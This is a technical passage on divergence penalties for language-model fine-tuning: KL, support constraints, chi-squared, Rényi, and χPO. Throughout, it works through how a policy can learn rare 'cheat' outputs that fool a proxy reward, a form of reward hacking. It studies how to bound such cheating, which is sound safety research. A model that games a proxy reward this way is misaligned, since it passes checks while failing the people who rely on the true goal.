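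The example is a favorable case because a common, honest output receives nearly as much reward as the cheat. If only the cheat received any reward, each optimum would give it the probability in the last column. By that measure, forward KL is also much worse than reverse KL, which supports the claim, but chi-squared and the cap are much better. These two limits can't be much worse than reverse KL in general, because a cap of k keeps reverse KL at or below log k, and a chi-squared limit of c keeps it at or below log(1 + c). Cohen and colleagues prefer KL because an outcome that is impossible under the reference remains impossible, but this is also true of both of these limits.

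When the proxy is a pass-or-fail check, the sound solution and the cheat can both pass and tie for the best score. Total variation then allows any split of the extra probability between them. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the cheat stays half a million times rarer than the sound solution.

### Why offline reinforcement learning limits support

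*PIQL* (2025) defines the exact form of a support constraint as the set of policies for which π(a|s) = 0 whenever the reference gives action a zero probability in state s. KL regularization also rules out these actions, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer it to total variation. Unlike KL, the support constraint does not limit how often the policy takes any other action.

Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The reference policy is the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The agent estimates the long-run reward of each action with a function Q, then prefers actions with high Q. For actions absent from the data, Q is an extrapolation. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained a standard algorithm on data from a simulated hopping robot. The resulting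 agent did much worse than the one that gathered the data, even when both learned from the same stream of experience. When trained on a million steps from an expert, it quickly learned to take actions that the expert did not, because their extrapolated Q values were high. An offline agent cannot try such actions and correct its estimates, as an agent acting in its environment would.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly, and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. In deterministic environments with finitely many states, an idealized version of BCQ provably performs at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

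Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, objected that BCQ still keeps the new policy too close to the behaviour policy's action frequencies. If the data came from nearly random behaviour, a policy forced to resemble it will also be nearly random, even when the data contain enough information to learn a good one. In their gridworld, the goal is at the bottom left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom right and only occasionally explores. The dataset should therefore limit which actions the agent takes but not how often it takes them. A 2024 survey, *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, gives the same reason and adds that requiring the two distributions to be close does the most harm when the behaviour policy is far from optimal.

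Kumar and colleagues use a threshold in place of exact support. With τ as the threshold, a policy must give zero probability to any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below τ. They prove that this limits how far the states an agent visits can drift from the data. The relevant coefficient is at most its value for the behaviour policy multiplied by

1 + γ(1 − τ) / ((1 − γ) f(τ)),

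where γ is the discount on future rewards and f(τ) is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that permitted actions can reach. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and a rarest state at one in a thousand, the factor is about 98,000. It does show the trade-off, since a lower threshold admits better policies but lets them reach states with less data. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding cost in performance. If excluding actions loses at most α of value in a single step, the total loss is at most α/(1 − γ), or 100α at the same discount.

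The threshold is hard to enforce because the behaviour policy is usually unknown. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, compares small samples of actions from the two policies using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the case for using this distance as a support constraint rests largely on empirical evidence. It also reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets.

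SPOT, the method of Wu and colleagues, fits a model of the behaviour policy's probability density and penalizes actions where the density is low. They reported the best results of the time on standard offline benchmarks. They start from a constraint that holds in every state but call it impractical to solve, so they require only that the average log-density exceed log τ. This constraint is much weaker for rare actions. With discrete actions, choosing an action of probability p in a share q of states adds q log(1/p) to the average negative log-probability, which must stay below log(1/τ). This is the same logarithmic penalty as under reverse KL. At τ = 0.01, an agent could choose one-in-a-million actions in a third of all states, provided its actions elsewhere were nearly certain under the behaviour policy.

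Later methods constrain the policy even less inside the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only the probability that falls outside the support, and uses a diffusion model to find the support's boundary. A 2023 method called InAC divides out the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) explains that InAC's policy is proportional to exp(A/α) on every supported action, where A is the action's estimated advantage over the average and α here sets how sharply the policy prefers better actions. If two actions have the same advantage but behaviour probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001, InAC gives each a probability of one half.

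A support constraint ignores how often the old policy took each action, which is sensible when those frequencies reflect a clumsy driver or a random explorer. It also assumes that Q is reasonably accurate wherever there are any data, an assumption Kumar and colleagues defend for large neural networks. But when the reference is a pretrained language model, developers trust it partly because it rarely cheats, and a support constraint discards that information about frequency.

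### What a support constraint leaves open

An exact support constraint excludes almost nothing for language models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text the generation rules permit has a positive probability, unless developers mask some tokens. The constraint therefore allows q = 1 for the yardstick event.

A threshold τ on the reference probability of complete outputs excludes individually rare ones and caps the density ratio at 1/τ. The ratio reaches this cap when an output with reference probability exactly τ rises to probability 1. Capping the ratio at 10 would require a threshold of 0.1, which leaves the policy at most ten different outputs per prompt.

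The threshold must be far lower for long outputs. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under the reference, has a total probability of about 10^−46, so a threshold that admits ordinary long answers has to be smaller still. A one-in-a-million class of cheats might consist of 10^30 programs with a probability of 10^−36 each. All of them would pass, so the constraint allows a policy that produces only these programs. Applying the threshold to the class as a whole would exclude them, but someone would have to define the class first. Forbidding every class with a total probability below τ would not work, because if each output has a probability below τ, the rule forbids them all.

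*The Invisible Leash* addresses the same difficulty in measuring which problems a model can solve. It compares the total probability of all correct answers to a question with a threshold, and estimates that total by sampling, usually with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. One model in the study, ProRL-1.5B-v2, was trained with KL regularization and periodic resets of the reference. It solved 48 questions on which its base model had produced no correct answers, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Some of the 48 may be sampling luck, because zero successes in 2,048 attempts show only that the success rate is probably below about 0.15%. Still, outputs that do not appear in a test of this size can become observable after training. This was uncommon across six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, where new successes were at most 2% of the trained model's total.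 The study counted correct answers, so it does not measure how often rare errors become observable in the same way.

Developers more often apply thresholds to single tokens when sampling text from a model. Top-p sampling sorts the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a chosen level, usually 0.9 to 0.95 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. Both discard the least likely tokens, but probability is a crude guide to quality. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) notes that top-p sampling can then discard "was" and "'s", which are also good continuations. Where many tokens are plausible, top-p sampling can keep some poor ones.

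Finlayson and colleagues show that a token probability threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) is guaranteed to remove every token that has zero probability in real text, provided the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ. If the model may underestimate probabilities by up to a factor of two, the threshold is 0.5, and at most one token can remain. When a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the first and keep the second. Their alternative uses the structure of the model's output layer to identify some good tokens regardless of rank. It did better than thresholds in pilot tests when sampling was close to always choosing the most likely token.

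Sampling from a truncated reference is much safer than using the same truncation as a constraint on training. Top-p sampling at 0.9 rescales the surviving tokens, which raises their probabilities by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A policy trained with only the truncation constraint can give any surviving token a probability of 1. Suppose a cheat needs ten particular tokens in a row, each with reference probability 0.25. Top-p at 0.9 never removes a token that likely, so the constraint allows the whole sequence. Training can then raise the sequence's probability from 0.25^10, about one in a million, to 1.

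Using the truncated model as the reference combines truncation with a KL limit. The policy could then never produce a removed token, but the ten-token cheat would still be possible and would use the usual logarithmic amount of KL.

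## Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the trained policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. To see this, expand the square in its definition and use the fact that w has a mean of 1 under the reference:

χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_ref[w²] − 1 = E_π[w] − 1.

The last step holds because weighting by w turns a mean under the reference into a mean under the policy. The mean ratio, 1 + χ², is the coverage coefficient of offline reinforcement learning, where it measures how well data from the reference cover the policy.

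The difference is large for rare outputs. The policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise produces a one-in-a-million event has a KL divergence of 0.082 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100. If the event were a million times rarer, chi-squared would rise to 100 million, but KL would rise only to 0.22 nats.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, raises the ratio to a chosen power:

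D_α = log E_ref[w^α] / (α − 1) = log E_π[w^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

At α = 2, the Rényi divergence D_α is log E_ref[w²], which equals log(1 + χ²). A chi-squared limit of 9 and an order-2 Rényi limit of ln 10 are therefore the same constraint. For a given pair of policies, D_α never falls as α rises, so the same numerical limit is stricter at a higher order.

Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, so a limit of 9 in their notation is 18 here. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the half, but it also describes the coverage coefficient as a chi-squared divergence, when the coefficient is actually the divergence plus one.

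### How common a rare event can become

For chi-squared, the two-outcome formula simplifies to

(q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p) = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Setting this to at most c gives

q ≤ p + √(c p(1 − p)).

With c = 9 and p = 10^−6, the bound is 0.003. A policy that has one density ratio inside the event and another outside it reaches the bound.

The Rényi bound uses Hölder's inequality, which says that for non-negative X and Y, E[XY] is at most (E[X^α])^(1/α) × (E[Y^α′])^(1/α′), where α′ = α/(α − 1). Let X be the density ratio, and let Y be 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. The mean of XY under the reference is then q, and the mean of Y^α′ is p. If D_α is at most ρ, the mean of w^α is at most exp((α − 1)ρ), so

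q ≤ (exp(ρ) p)^((α−1)/α).

At order 4 and ρ = ln 10, the bound is (10^−5)^(3/4), or 0.00018. It is nearly exact at that order but loose near order 1. At order 1.1 it gives 0.35, while the two-outcome formula gives 0.12.

The next table uses the two-outcome formula and the yardstick budgets throughout. Its first column could describe a correct answer that the reference produces once in a hundred attempts.

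| Limit | Largest q, p = 0.01 | Largest q, p = 10^−6 | Largest q, p = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, 2.303 nats | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| Rényi, order 1.5, 2.303 | 0.42 | 0.017 | 0.00017 |
| Chi-squared, 9 | 0.31 | 0.0030 | 0.000003 |
| Rényi, order 4, 2.303 | 0.18 | 0.00018 | 5.6 × 10^−9 |
| Density-ratio cap, 10 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 10^−11 |

Rarity now gives real protection. Under a chi-squared limit, the maximum q falls with the square root of p, so if one event is a million times rarer than another under p, its maximum q is a thousand times smaller. The ratio q/p is still unbounded as p shrinks. It can reach 3,000 for the one-in-a-million event and three million for the event with p = 10^−12. The same limit also restricts useful changes, as the first column shows. It holds the one-in-a-million event to 0.3%, but it also prevents a correct answer from rising from 1% to more than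 31%, whereas KL would allow 64%.

Higher orders also do better when each limit is just large enough to allow the same useful change. In the coding example, the shift from the incomplete solution to the sound one uses 0.016 nats of KL, 0.033 of chi-squared and 0.060 of order-4 Rényi divergence. With limits set at those values, the one-in-a-million event can reach 0.24% of outputs under KL, 0.018% under chi-squared and 0.0021% under order 4. Holding the event to one in a hundred thousand would require a chi-squared limit of 0.000081, about 400 times too small for the useful change.

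These bounds also let a developer use tests of the reference to find a maximum failure rate for the trained policy. If 10,000 samples from the reference contain no instances of a failure, its probability under the reference is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. A chi-squared limit of 9 then keeps the failure below roughly 5% of the trained policy's outputs. The order-4 limit keeps it below 1.3%, while the KL limit only keeps it below 36%.

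### Probability preservation

Cryptographers call the Rényi bound probability preservation. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p against an idealized scheme, and the real scheme draws its random numbers from a slightly different distribution. A total variation bound adds the distance between the two distributions to p, so that distance must be about as small as p for the bound to be useful. With an order-2 Rényi divergence of ln 10, an attack that succeeds with probability 2^−128 against the ideal scheme succeeds with probability at most about 2^−62 against the real one. The proof loses about half its bits of security but needs only a moderate divergence. *Rényi Resolvability and Its Applications to the Wiretap Channel* (2017) cites a 2015 paper by Bai, Langlois and colleagues that improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography by using Rényi divergence rather than total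 variation.

Cryptographic papers often define Rényi divergence without the logarithm. *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) uses R_α, the exponential of the divergence defined here, so the bound becomes (R_α p)^((α−1)/α). The "Rényi divergence" in *Strong Hardness of Privacy from Weak Traitor Tracing* (2016) is the order-2 case, 1 + χ². That paper also uses the inequality that total variation is at most half the square root of chi-squared.

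The same bound appears in differential privacy, which limits what a published statistic can reveal about any one person. In its strict form, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any set of results by at most exp(ε), which is a density-ratio cap. Adding normally distributed noise to a statistic cannot meet this requirement at any finite ε, because the ratio of two shifted normal densities is unbounded. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed a Rényi limit instead. He interprets the resulting inequality as a guarantee that a "bad outcome" that is unlikely without a person's data stays fairly unlikely when their data is included.

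The same difficulty arises for a robot whose actions follow a normal distribution. Shifting the mean action by one standard deviation violates every cap on the density ratio, yet the Rényi divergence of order α is only α/2. Suppose the most extreme actions in the direction of the shift have a total probability of 10^−6 under the reference. After the shift, their probability is 0.000087. The order-2 bound on this probability is 0.0016, while the best order for this event, about 5.3, gives 0.00012. Knowing the divergence at several orders therefore allows a tighter bound than fixing one order in advance.

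Mironov's privacy definition limits the divergence in both directions, so he also obtains a lower bound, which prevents outcomes from becoming too rare. A limit on D_α(π, π_ref) alone does not prevent this. The policy that set the yardstick meets the limit at every order but never produces nine tenths of the reference's outputs. The limit would not preserve any warnings or refusals among those outputs that the developer wants to keep.

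### How errors carry over from the reference to the policy

A rare failure is one kind of proxy error. Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let s be the root-mean-square error under the reference, √E_ref[e²]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at order 2, gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[w|e|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] × √E_ref[e²] = s √(1 + χ²).

At a chi-squared limit of 9, the policy's mean absolute error is thus at most 3.16 times the root-mean-square error on the reference's own outputs. Subtracting the means first gives a version that tends to zero with the budget:

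E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference.

A KL limit does not cap the mean error at any fixed multiple of s. If the error is 1 on a one-in-a-million event and 0 elsewhere, s is 0.001, and the yardstick KL limit allows a mean error of 0.20, or 200 times s. For an event with probability 10^−12, it allows about 95,000 times s. The chi-squared limit caps the mean error at 3.16 times s in both cases.

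Huang and colleagues use this property to justify chi-squared regularization when a reward model learns from human preferences. Adding a constant to every reward would not change which of two outputs is preferred, so the researchers bound the error in the reward difference between an output of the trained policy and an output of the reference. Up to a constant factor, the mean error in this difference is at most the root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference times the square root of the coverage coefficient.

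For a Rényi limit of ρ at order α, Hölder's inequality gives

E_π|e| ≤ exp((α − 1)ρ/α) × (E_ref|e|^α′)^(1/α′), with α′ = α/(α − 1).

The Rényi order determines which moment of the error must be finite. This is the third moment for order 1.5, the second for order 2, and the moment of order 4/3 for order 4, so higher orders allow heavier tails. If the error e is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere, the inequality reduces to the rare-event bound.

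The same inequalities apply to the proxy reward, so they also bound how much it can improve under a given limit. Under a chi-squared limit c, the mean proxy reward can rise by at most √c times its standard deviation under the reference. For a pass-or-fail check that the reference passes 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.0995, so a limit of 9 allows the pass rate to rise by at most 30 percentage points. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) similarly finds that the reward's tails under the reference policy limit how much the reward can improve within a KL budget. It adds that the KL bound may not be tight when the optimized policy's tails satisfy a condition stated in terms of Rényi divergence.

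### The Pareto error under chi-squared and Rényi limits

No KL budget controls the earlier Pareto error, which has P(X > v) = v^(−a). A chi-squared budget controls it if and only if the error has finite variance, which requires a > 2.

At a = 3, the error has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866 under the reference. A chi-squared limit of 9 therefore keeps the policy's mean error below 1.5 + 3 × 0.866 = 4.10. The worst policy within the limit has a mean error of 4.07. It never produces outputs with an error below 1.36, and above that threshold its density ratio is proportional to the excess.

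Below a = 2, a policy can again concentrate on the far tail. Chi-squared lets the outputs with an error above v reach a probability of about √c × v^(−a/2), so they can add at least

√c × v^(1 − a/2)

to the mean error, which grows without limit when a is below 2. At a = 1.5 and c = 9, a threshold of 10,000 contributes at least 30, a threshold of 100 million at least 300, and a threshold of a trillion at least 3,000. The failure is slower than under KL, where a threshold of 10,000 already contributes about 2,000, but it is still a failure.

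The earlier KL example used a = 2, the borderline case. Concentrating on a single threshold contributes only about 3, however high the threshold is. But the variance is infinite, and a policy can exploit this by raising the ratio linearly with the error up to some maximum M and holding it constant beyond that. With M at a million, the mean error rises from 2 to about 17.5 within the same limit of 9. With M at a trillion, it reaches 24. The mean error grows without limit, as the square root of log M, but in practice the damage is mild compared with the contribution of 83,000 that was possible under KL at a threshold of a million.

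A Rényi limit of order α controls the Pareto error when a exceeds α/(α − 1), so order 4 works for any a above 4/3. With an order-4 limit of ln 10, Hölder's inequality keeps the mean error below 12.8 at a = 2 and below 29.2 at a = 1.5. Some finite order controls each Pareto error with a finite mean, but no single finite order controls them all. At a = 1.1, for example, the order has to exceed 11. A developer rarely knows a, and so rarely knows how high the order must be.

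### The optimum under a chi-squared penalty

Suppose training maximizes

E_π[r] − (β/2) χ².

The factor of one half makes β comparable with the strength of a KL penalty, because KL is close to half of chi-squared when all the ratios are near 1. In terms of w, the objective is E_ref[w r] − (β/2) E_ref[(w − 1)²], where w has to be non-negative and have a mean of 1. Let λ be the multiplier that enforces the mean. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives r − λ = β(w − 1). If this equation would make w negative, the best permitted value is zero, so

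w(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β).

The multiplier λ is at least the mean reward under the reference. Otherwise 1 + (r − λ)/β would have a mean above 1, and replacing its negative values with zero could only raise the mean further. For rewards between 0 and R_max, λ is therefore never negative, and no ratio exceeds

1 + R_max/β.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the ceiling is 11, compared with exp(10), or about 22,026, under a KL penalty of the same strength. In the earlier case, where only a one-in-a-million cheat earns a reward of 1, the chi-squared optimum produces the cheat 11 times in a million at β = 0.1 and 21 times in a million at β = 0.05. The KL optimum produces it 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

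Comparing the two penalties at equal β makes chi-squared look better than it is, because its ceiling also restricts good outputs. If the only rewarded output is a correct answer with reference probability 0.01, then at β = 0.1 the KL-optimal policy produces it 99.6% of the time and the chi-squared-optimal policy 10.9%. A developer would respond by lowering β, which removes the difference for a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward. All passing outputs share one ratio and all failing outputs share another, so once both penalties produce the same pass rate, they produce the same policy.

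KL and chi-squared penalties differ when a cheating answer scores higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest answer with reference probability 0.01 earns a reward of 0.8, a cheating answer with reference probability one in a million earns 1, and everything else earns 0. For the honest answer to make up 99% of outputs, β must be about 0.087 for KL and 0.0081 for chi-squared. The cheating answer is then about eight times as likely under KL (0.00098) as under chi-squared (0.00012).

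The gap widens on other prompts, because developers normally use one β for all of them. On a harder prompt where only the cheat earns any reward, the same settings make the cheat 8.9% of outputs under KL and still about 0.012% under chi-squared. Chi-squared is therefore most useful where the reference rarely gives an honest answer that scores well, which is also where cheating increases a policy's reward the most.

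### A lower bound on the true reward

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound shows what the penalty does for the true reward. For any positive β, s√(1 + χ²) is at most (β/2)(1 + χ²) + s²/(2β), because the square of β√(1 + χ²) − s cannot be negative. Therefore

E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[proxy reward] − (β/2)χ² − β/2 − s²/(2β).

The last two terms do not depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized proxy reward also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism in the face of uncertainty, which means choosing the policy that does best in the worst case the data allow.

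The optimum's penalized reward is at least as high as the reference's, and the reference's mean proxy reward is at least its mean true reward minus s. If β = s, the optimum's mean true reward is therefore at most 2s below the reference's. Suppose ordinary outputs have a proxy and true reward of 0.5, while a one-in-a-million cheat has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Then s is 0.001. With β also set to 0.001, the chi-squared optimum produces the cheat about once in 2,000 outputs, which lowers its mean true reward by 0.00025, well within the bound of 0.002. The KL optimum at the same β produces the cheat almost every time, which lowers its mean true reward by almost 0.5.

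The guarantee depends on knowing s or an upper bound on it. A reward model's error on a test set may not reflect the rare failures that dominate s when their errors are large.

### Zero probabilities and unbounded rewards

The chi-squared optimum assigns exactly zero probability to any output with a reward below λ − β. If half of the reference's outputs pass a check and half fail, the optimum at β = 0.1 never produces a failing output. If the check wrongly rejects a correct answer, the policy stops producing it, so further sampling from the policy cannot reveal the mistake. The practical difference from KL is small in this example, because the KL optimum would produce a failing output only about once in 22,000 samples.

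The zeros matter more for algorithms that recover a reward from the ratio w. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for the optimum under an f-divergence by inverting the derivative f′, which requires f′ to be undefined at zero. For reverse KL, the derivative falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, which keeps every output's probability positive. For chi-squared, the derivative is 2(w − 1), which equals −2 at zero, so the formula does not apply. Adding a KL term restores the condition, and Huang and colleagues use this mixture in their preference-learning algorithm.

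The ceiling 1 + R_max/β disappears in two cases. As β tends to zero, the ceiling grows without limit, and the policy moves all its probability to the outputs with the highest proxy reward. The second case is an unbounded reward, which has no R_max. If the reward has a finite variance σ², individual ratios rise linearly with the reward, without a cap, but the penalized objective still has an upper limit. The mean reward can rise by at most σ√χ², so the objective cannot exceed the reference's mean reward by more than σ²/(2β). For a Pareto reward with shape parameter a ≤ 2, the objective has no upper limit and there is no optimum.

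### Rényi limits and Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding optimum under a Rényi limit. When the limit binds, the ratio is proportional to

max(0, r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the threshold t depends on the budget. At order 2 this is the linear form above. At order 4, an output whose reward exceeds the threshold by a thousand times as much as another's receives only ten times the ratio. As the order grows, the ratio becomes constant above the threshold, as it does under a hard cap. The researchers credit the truncation at t with limiting the influence of extreme rewards, but the truncation removes outputs with low rewards. The restraint on extreme rewards comes from the power, which grows far more slowly than the exponential in the KL optimum.

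When the reference gives the highest-scoring outputs a total probability of at least exp(−ρ), the limit does not bind, and the optimal policy produces only those outputs. At the yardstick budget, a policy can therefore pass every time on any prompt where the reference passes at least 10% of the time.

The same paper proves that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 keeps the mean reward finite for Weibull-type tails, those no heavier than exp(−x^θ) after rescaling. Its earlier example, a selector that occasionally picks the largest of n draws, shows why. With a million draws and a 7.2% chance of picking the largest, the KL-based measure of dependence is 0.74 nats, while the order-2 Rényi version is 8.6 nats and grows roughly as log n.

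The theorem does not cover Pareto tails. Its bound on the gain also never falls below twice a measure of the reward's spread, even at a divergence of zero, so it does not imply that a tight limit on the divergence keeps the mean reward close to the reference's. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound does imply this for Weibull tails, because they have a finite variance.

A Rényi penalty behaves differently from a Rényi limit. If a policy always produces an event of reference probability p, and keeps the reference's proportions within that event, its ratio on the event is 1/p. Its Rényi divergence is log(1/p) at every order, the same as its KL divergence. The one-in-a-million cheat earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A penalty of 0.05 × D_α subtracts only 0.69 from the reward for always cheating, so always cheating scores higher than copying the reference at every order. A chi-squared penalty with the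 same coefficient β would subtract about 25,000.

At β = 0.1, the Rényi penalty for constant cheating is 1.38, which exceeds the reward. The order-2 optimum then produces the cheat about six times in a million, compared with 2.2% under KL. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the order-2 optimum jumps from almost no cheating to constant cheating. Gradual training that starts near the reference might not follow this jump, because at β = 0.05 the order-2 objective falls as the cheat's probability rises from about one in 100,000 to 10%.

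When the reward is heavy-tailed, an objective with a Rényi penalty has no optimum at any β. With a Weibull tail, always producing outputs with a reward above v gives an expected reward of at least v and a penalty of β v^θ. Since θ is below 1, the reward minus the penalty grows without bound as v increases. This matters for the evidence because Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for a limit but use a penalty in their experiments.

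Those experiments repeated the training runs on artificially heavy-tailed rewards with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps and was evaluated on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps. With the Rényi penalties, the score from the stronger reward model typically rose and levelled off instead of collapsing as it had under KL, and it kept increasing along with the proxy score. Adding Weibull noise to the rewards instead of raising them to a power gave the same pattern. In the attack on an unmodified reward model, orders 2 and 4 also gave a plateau instead of a collapse, and order 4 produced the lightest upper tail in the scores.

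These results are encouraging, but β was 1 at every order. Since D_α never decreases as α increases, the penalty in each Rényi run was at least as large as the KL penalty would have been for the same policy. A KL run with a larger β might also have avoided the collapse. Testing that would require comparing the methods at equal proxy reward, or after tuning β separately for each.

These divergences are also hard to estimate during training, because rare outputs with enormous ratios account for most of their value. For example, a policy that produces the one-in-a-million event 0.3% of the time uses up a chi-squared limit of 9. The event has a ratio of 3,000 and contributes 9 of the mean ratio of 10. A batch of 100 outputs misses the event about 74% of the time, and the estimated mean ratio is then close to 1, as if the policy had hardly changed. At Rényi order 4, the worst policy within the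 limit produces the event only once in about 5,600 outputs, so a batch is even more likely to miss it.

A penalty can still act on the event whenever it appears in a batch. The gradient of (β/2)χ² lowers an output's effective reward by β times its ratio. At β = 0.1 and a ratio of 3,000, the deduction is 300, while the reward is at most 1. The KL deduction is β times the logarithm of the ratio, or 0.8, which would leave the cheat with a positive effective reward.

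## Chi-squared preference optimization

Some methods learn from a fixed set of human choices, so they need not estimate a penalty from the policy's own samples. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO; Huang et al., ICLR 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty to one such method by changing a single function in its loss.

### Preference data and DPO

A preference dataset contains n prompts. For each prompt, the reference policy produces two outputs and a person chooses the better one. The Bradley-Terry model relates these choices to rewards. The probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

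σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on these choices without first fitting a separate reward model. It uses the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, r(y) = β log w(y) + β log Z. The term β log Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels from the difference in rewards. DPO therefore adjusts the policy to maximize the sum, over all pairs with y₁ preferred, of

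log σ(β log w(y₁) − β log w(y₂)).

The quantity β log w, which Huang and colleagues call the implicit reward, acts as a reward model contained in the policy. When the policy class consists of the KL optima for some set of reward models, DPO is equivalent to fitting one of those reward models by maximum likelihood and computing its KL optimum. DPO's density ratios can therefore be as large as those under any KL penalty.

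Overoptimization on a fixed dataset could occur because the data contain too little information for any method to do well, or because existing methods use that information poorly. χPO is an attempt to show that better methods can help.

### From log w to w + log w

DPO's substitution works for other divergences too. If a policy maximizes the mean reward minus β times an f-divergence, and every output keeps a positive probability, then

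r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues used this formula in 2023 to derive versions of DPO for a range of divergences. The formula fails when the chi-squared divergence is used by itself, because the optimal policy then gives some outputs zero probability.

Suppose half of the reference's outputs have a reward of 1, the other half have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. People then prefer the better output 73% of the time. With the penalty (β/2)χ², the formula predicts a preference of σ(0.1 × (w₁ − w₂)), where w₁ and w₂ are the ratios on the good and bad halves. Matching the data would require w₁ − w₂ = 10. No policy can do this, and so none can represent the true rewards, because the two ratios must average 1. Their difference is therefore at most 2, which gives a predicted preference of at most 55%.

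Adding a KL term solves the problem. The combined penalty is

(β/2)χ² + β KL,

which corresponds to f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w. Its derivative is

f′(w) = w + log w.

In the same case, the good half now has a ratio of 1.9993 and the bad half 0.0007, and the predicted preference is exactly 73%. The logarithm can become as negative as needed to fit the data without any ratio reaching zero. The KL term can have a much smaller weight, because the guarantee still holds, with slightly different constants, when γ log w replaces log w for any 0 < γ ≤ 1.

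χPO maximizes the sum over pairs of

log σ(clip[β(w(y₁) + log w(y₁)) − β(w(y₂) + log w(y₂))]),

where the clip limits the difference to between −2R_max and 2R_max. True reward differences never exceed R_max in size, so the clip does not prevent the policy from representing them.

The limit on the optimum's density ratios follows from the formula for r. Since the ratios average 1, some output has a ratio of at most 1, and for that output w + log w is at most 1. No other output's reward is more than R_max higher, so w + log w is at most 1 + R_max/β everywhere. When w is above 1, log w is positive. Hence

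w(y) ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

The same argument in the other direction gives w(y) ≥ exp(−R_max/β). If the one-in-a-million cheat is the only response that earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 now produces it about 9 times in a million, compared with 11 under the chi-squared penalty alone.

### The guarantee

Let J(π) be the mean true reward of a policy π, and C(π) its coverage coefficient, the mean of w under π. Let π̂ be the policy that χPO learns and π_c any policy to compare it with. Theorem 3.1 in Huang and colleagues' paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every π_c at once, up to a constant factor:

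J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R_max) √(C(π_c) L/n) + β C(π_c) + V² e^(4R_max) L/(βn).

Here L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and V is the largest difference between the implicit rewards of any two outputs under any of those policies. With the best β for a given π_c, only the first term remains:

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R_max) √(C(π_c) L/n).

The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. To come within ε of a comparison policy π_c, χPO needs a number of preference comparisons proportional to C(π_c)/ε², where C(π_c) is the policy's coverage coefficient. A policy that produces only the reference's best tenth of outputs has a coefficient of 10. A policy that always produces an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has a coefficient of a million, so coming within the same ε of it takes 100,000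 times as much data. The reference itself has a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy should never be much worse than the reference.

The number of comparisons DPO needs scales with the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could produce. So one badly covered policy can ruin the result even when a good policy is well covered.

The best β depends on C(π_c), the coefficient of a comparison policy π_c that the developer does not know. The developer can set β in proportion to 1/√n without knowing π_c, but the loss then grows with C(π_c) instead of its square root. In one setting, Huang and colleagues prove that a single β achieves the square-root rate against all comparison policies, but they do not know how to find that β from data.

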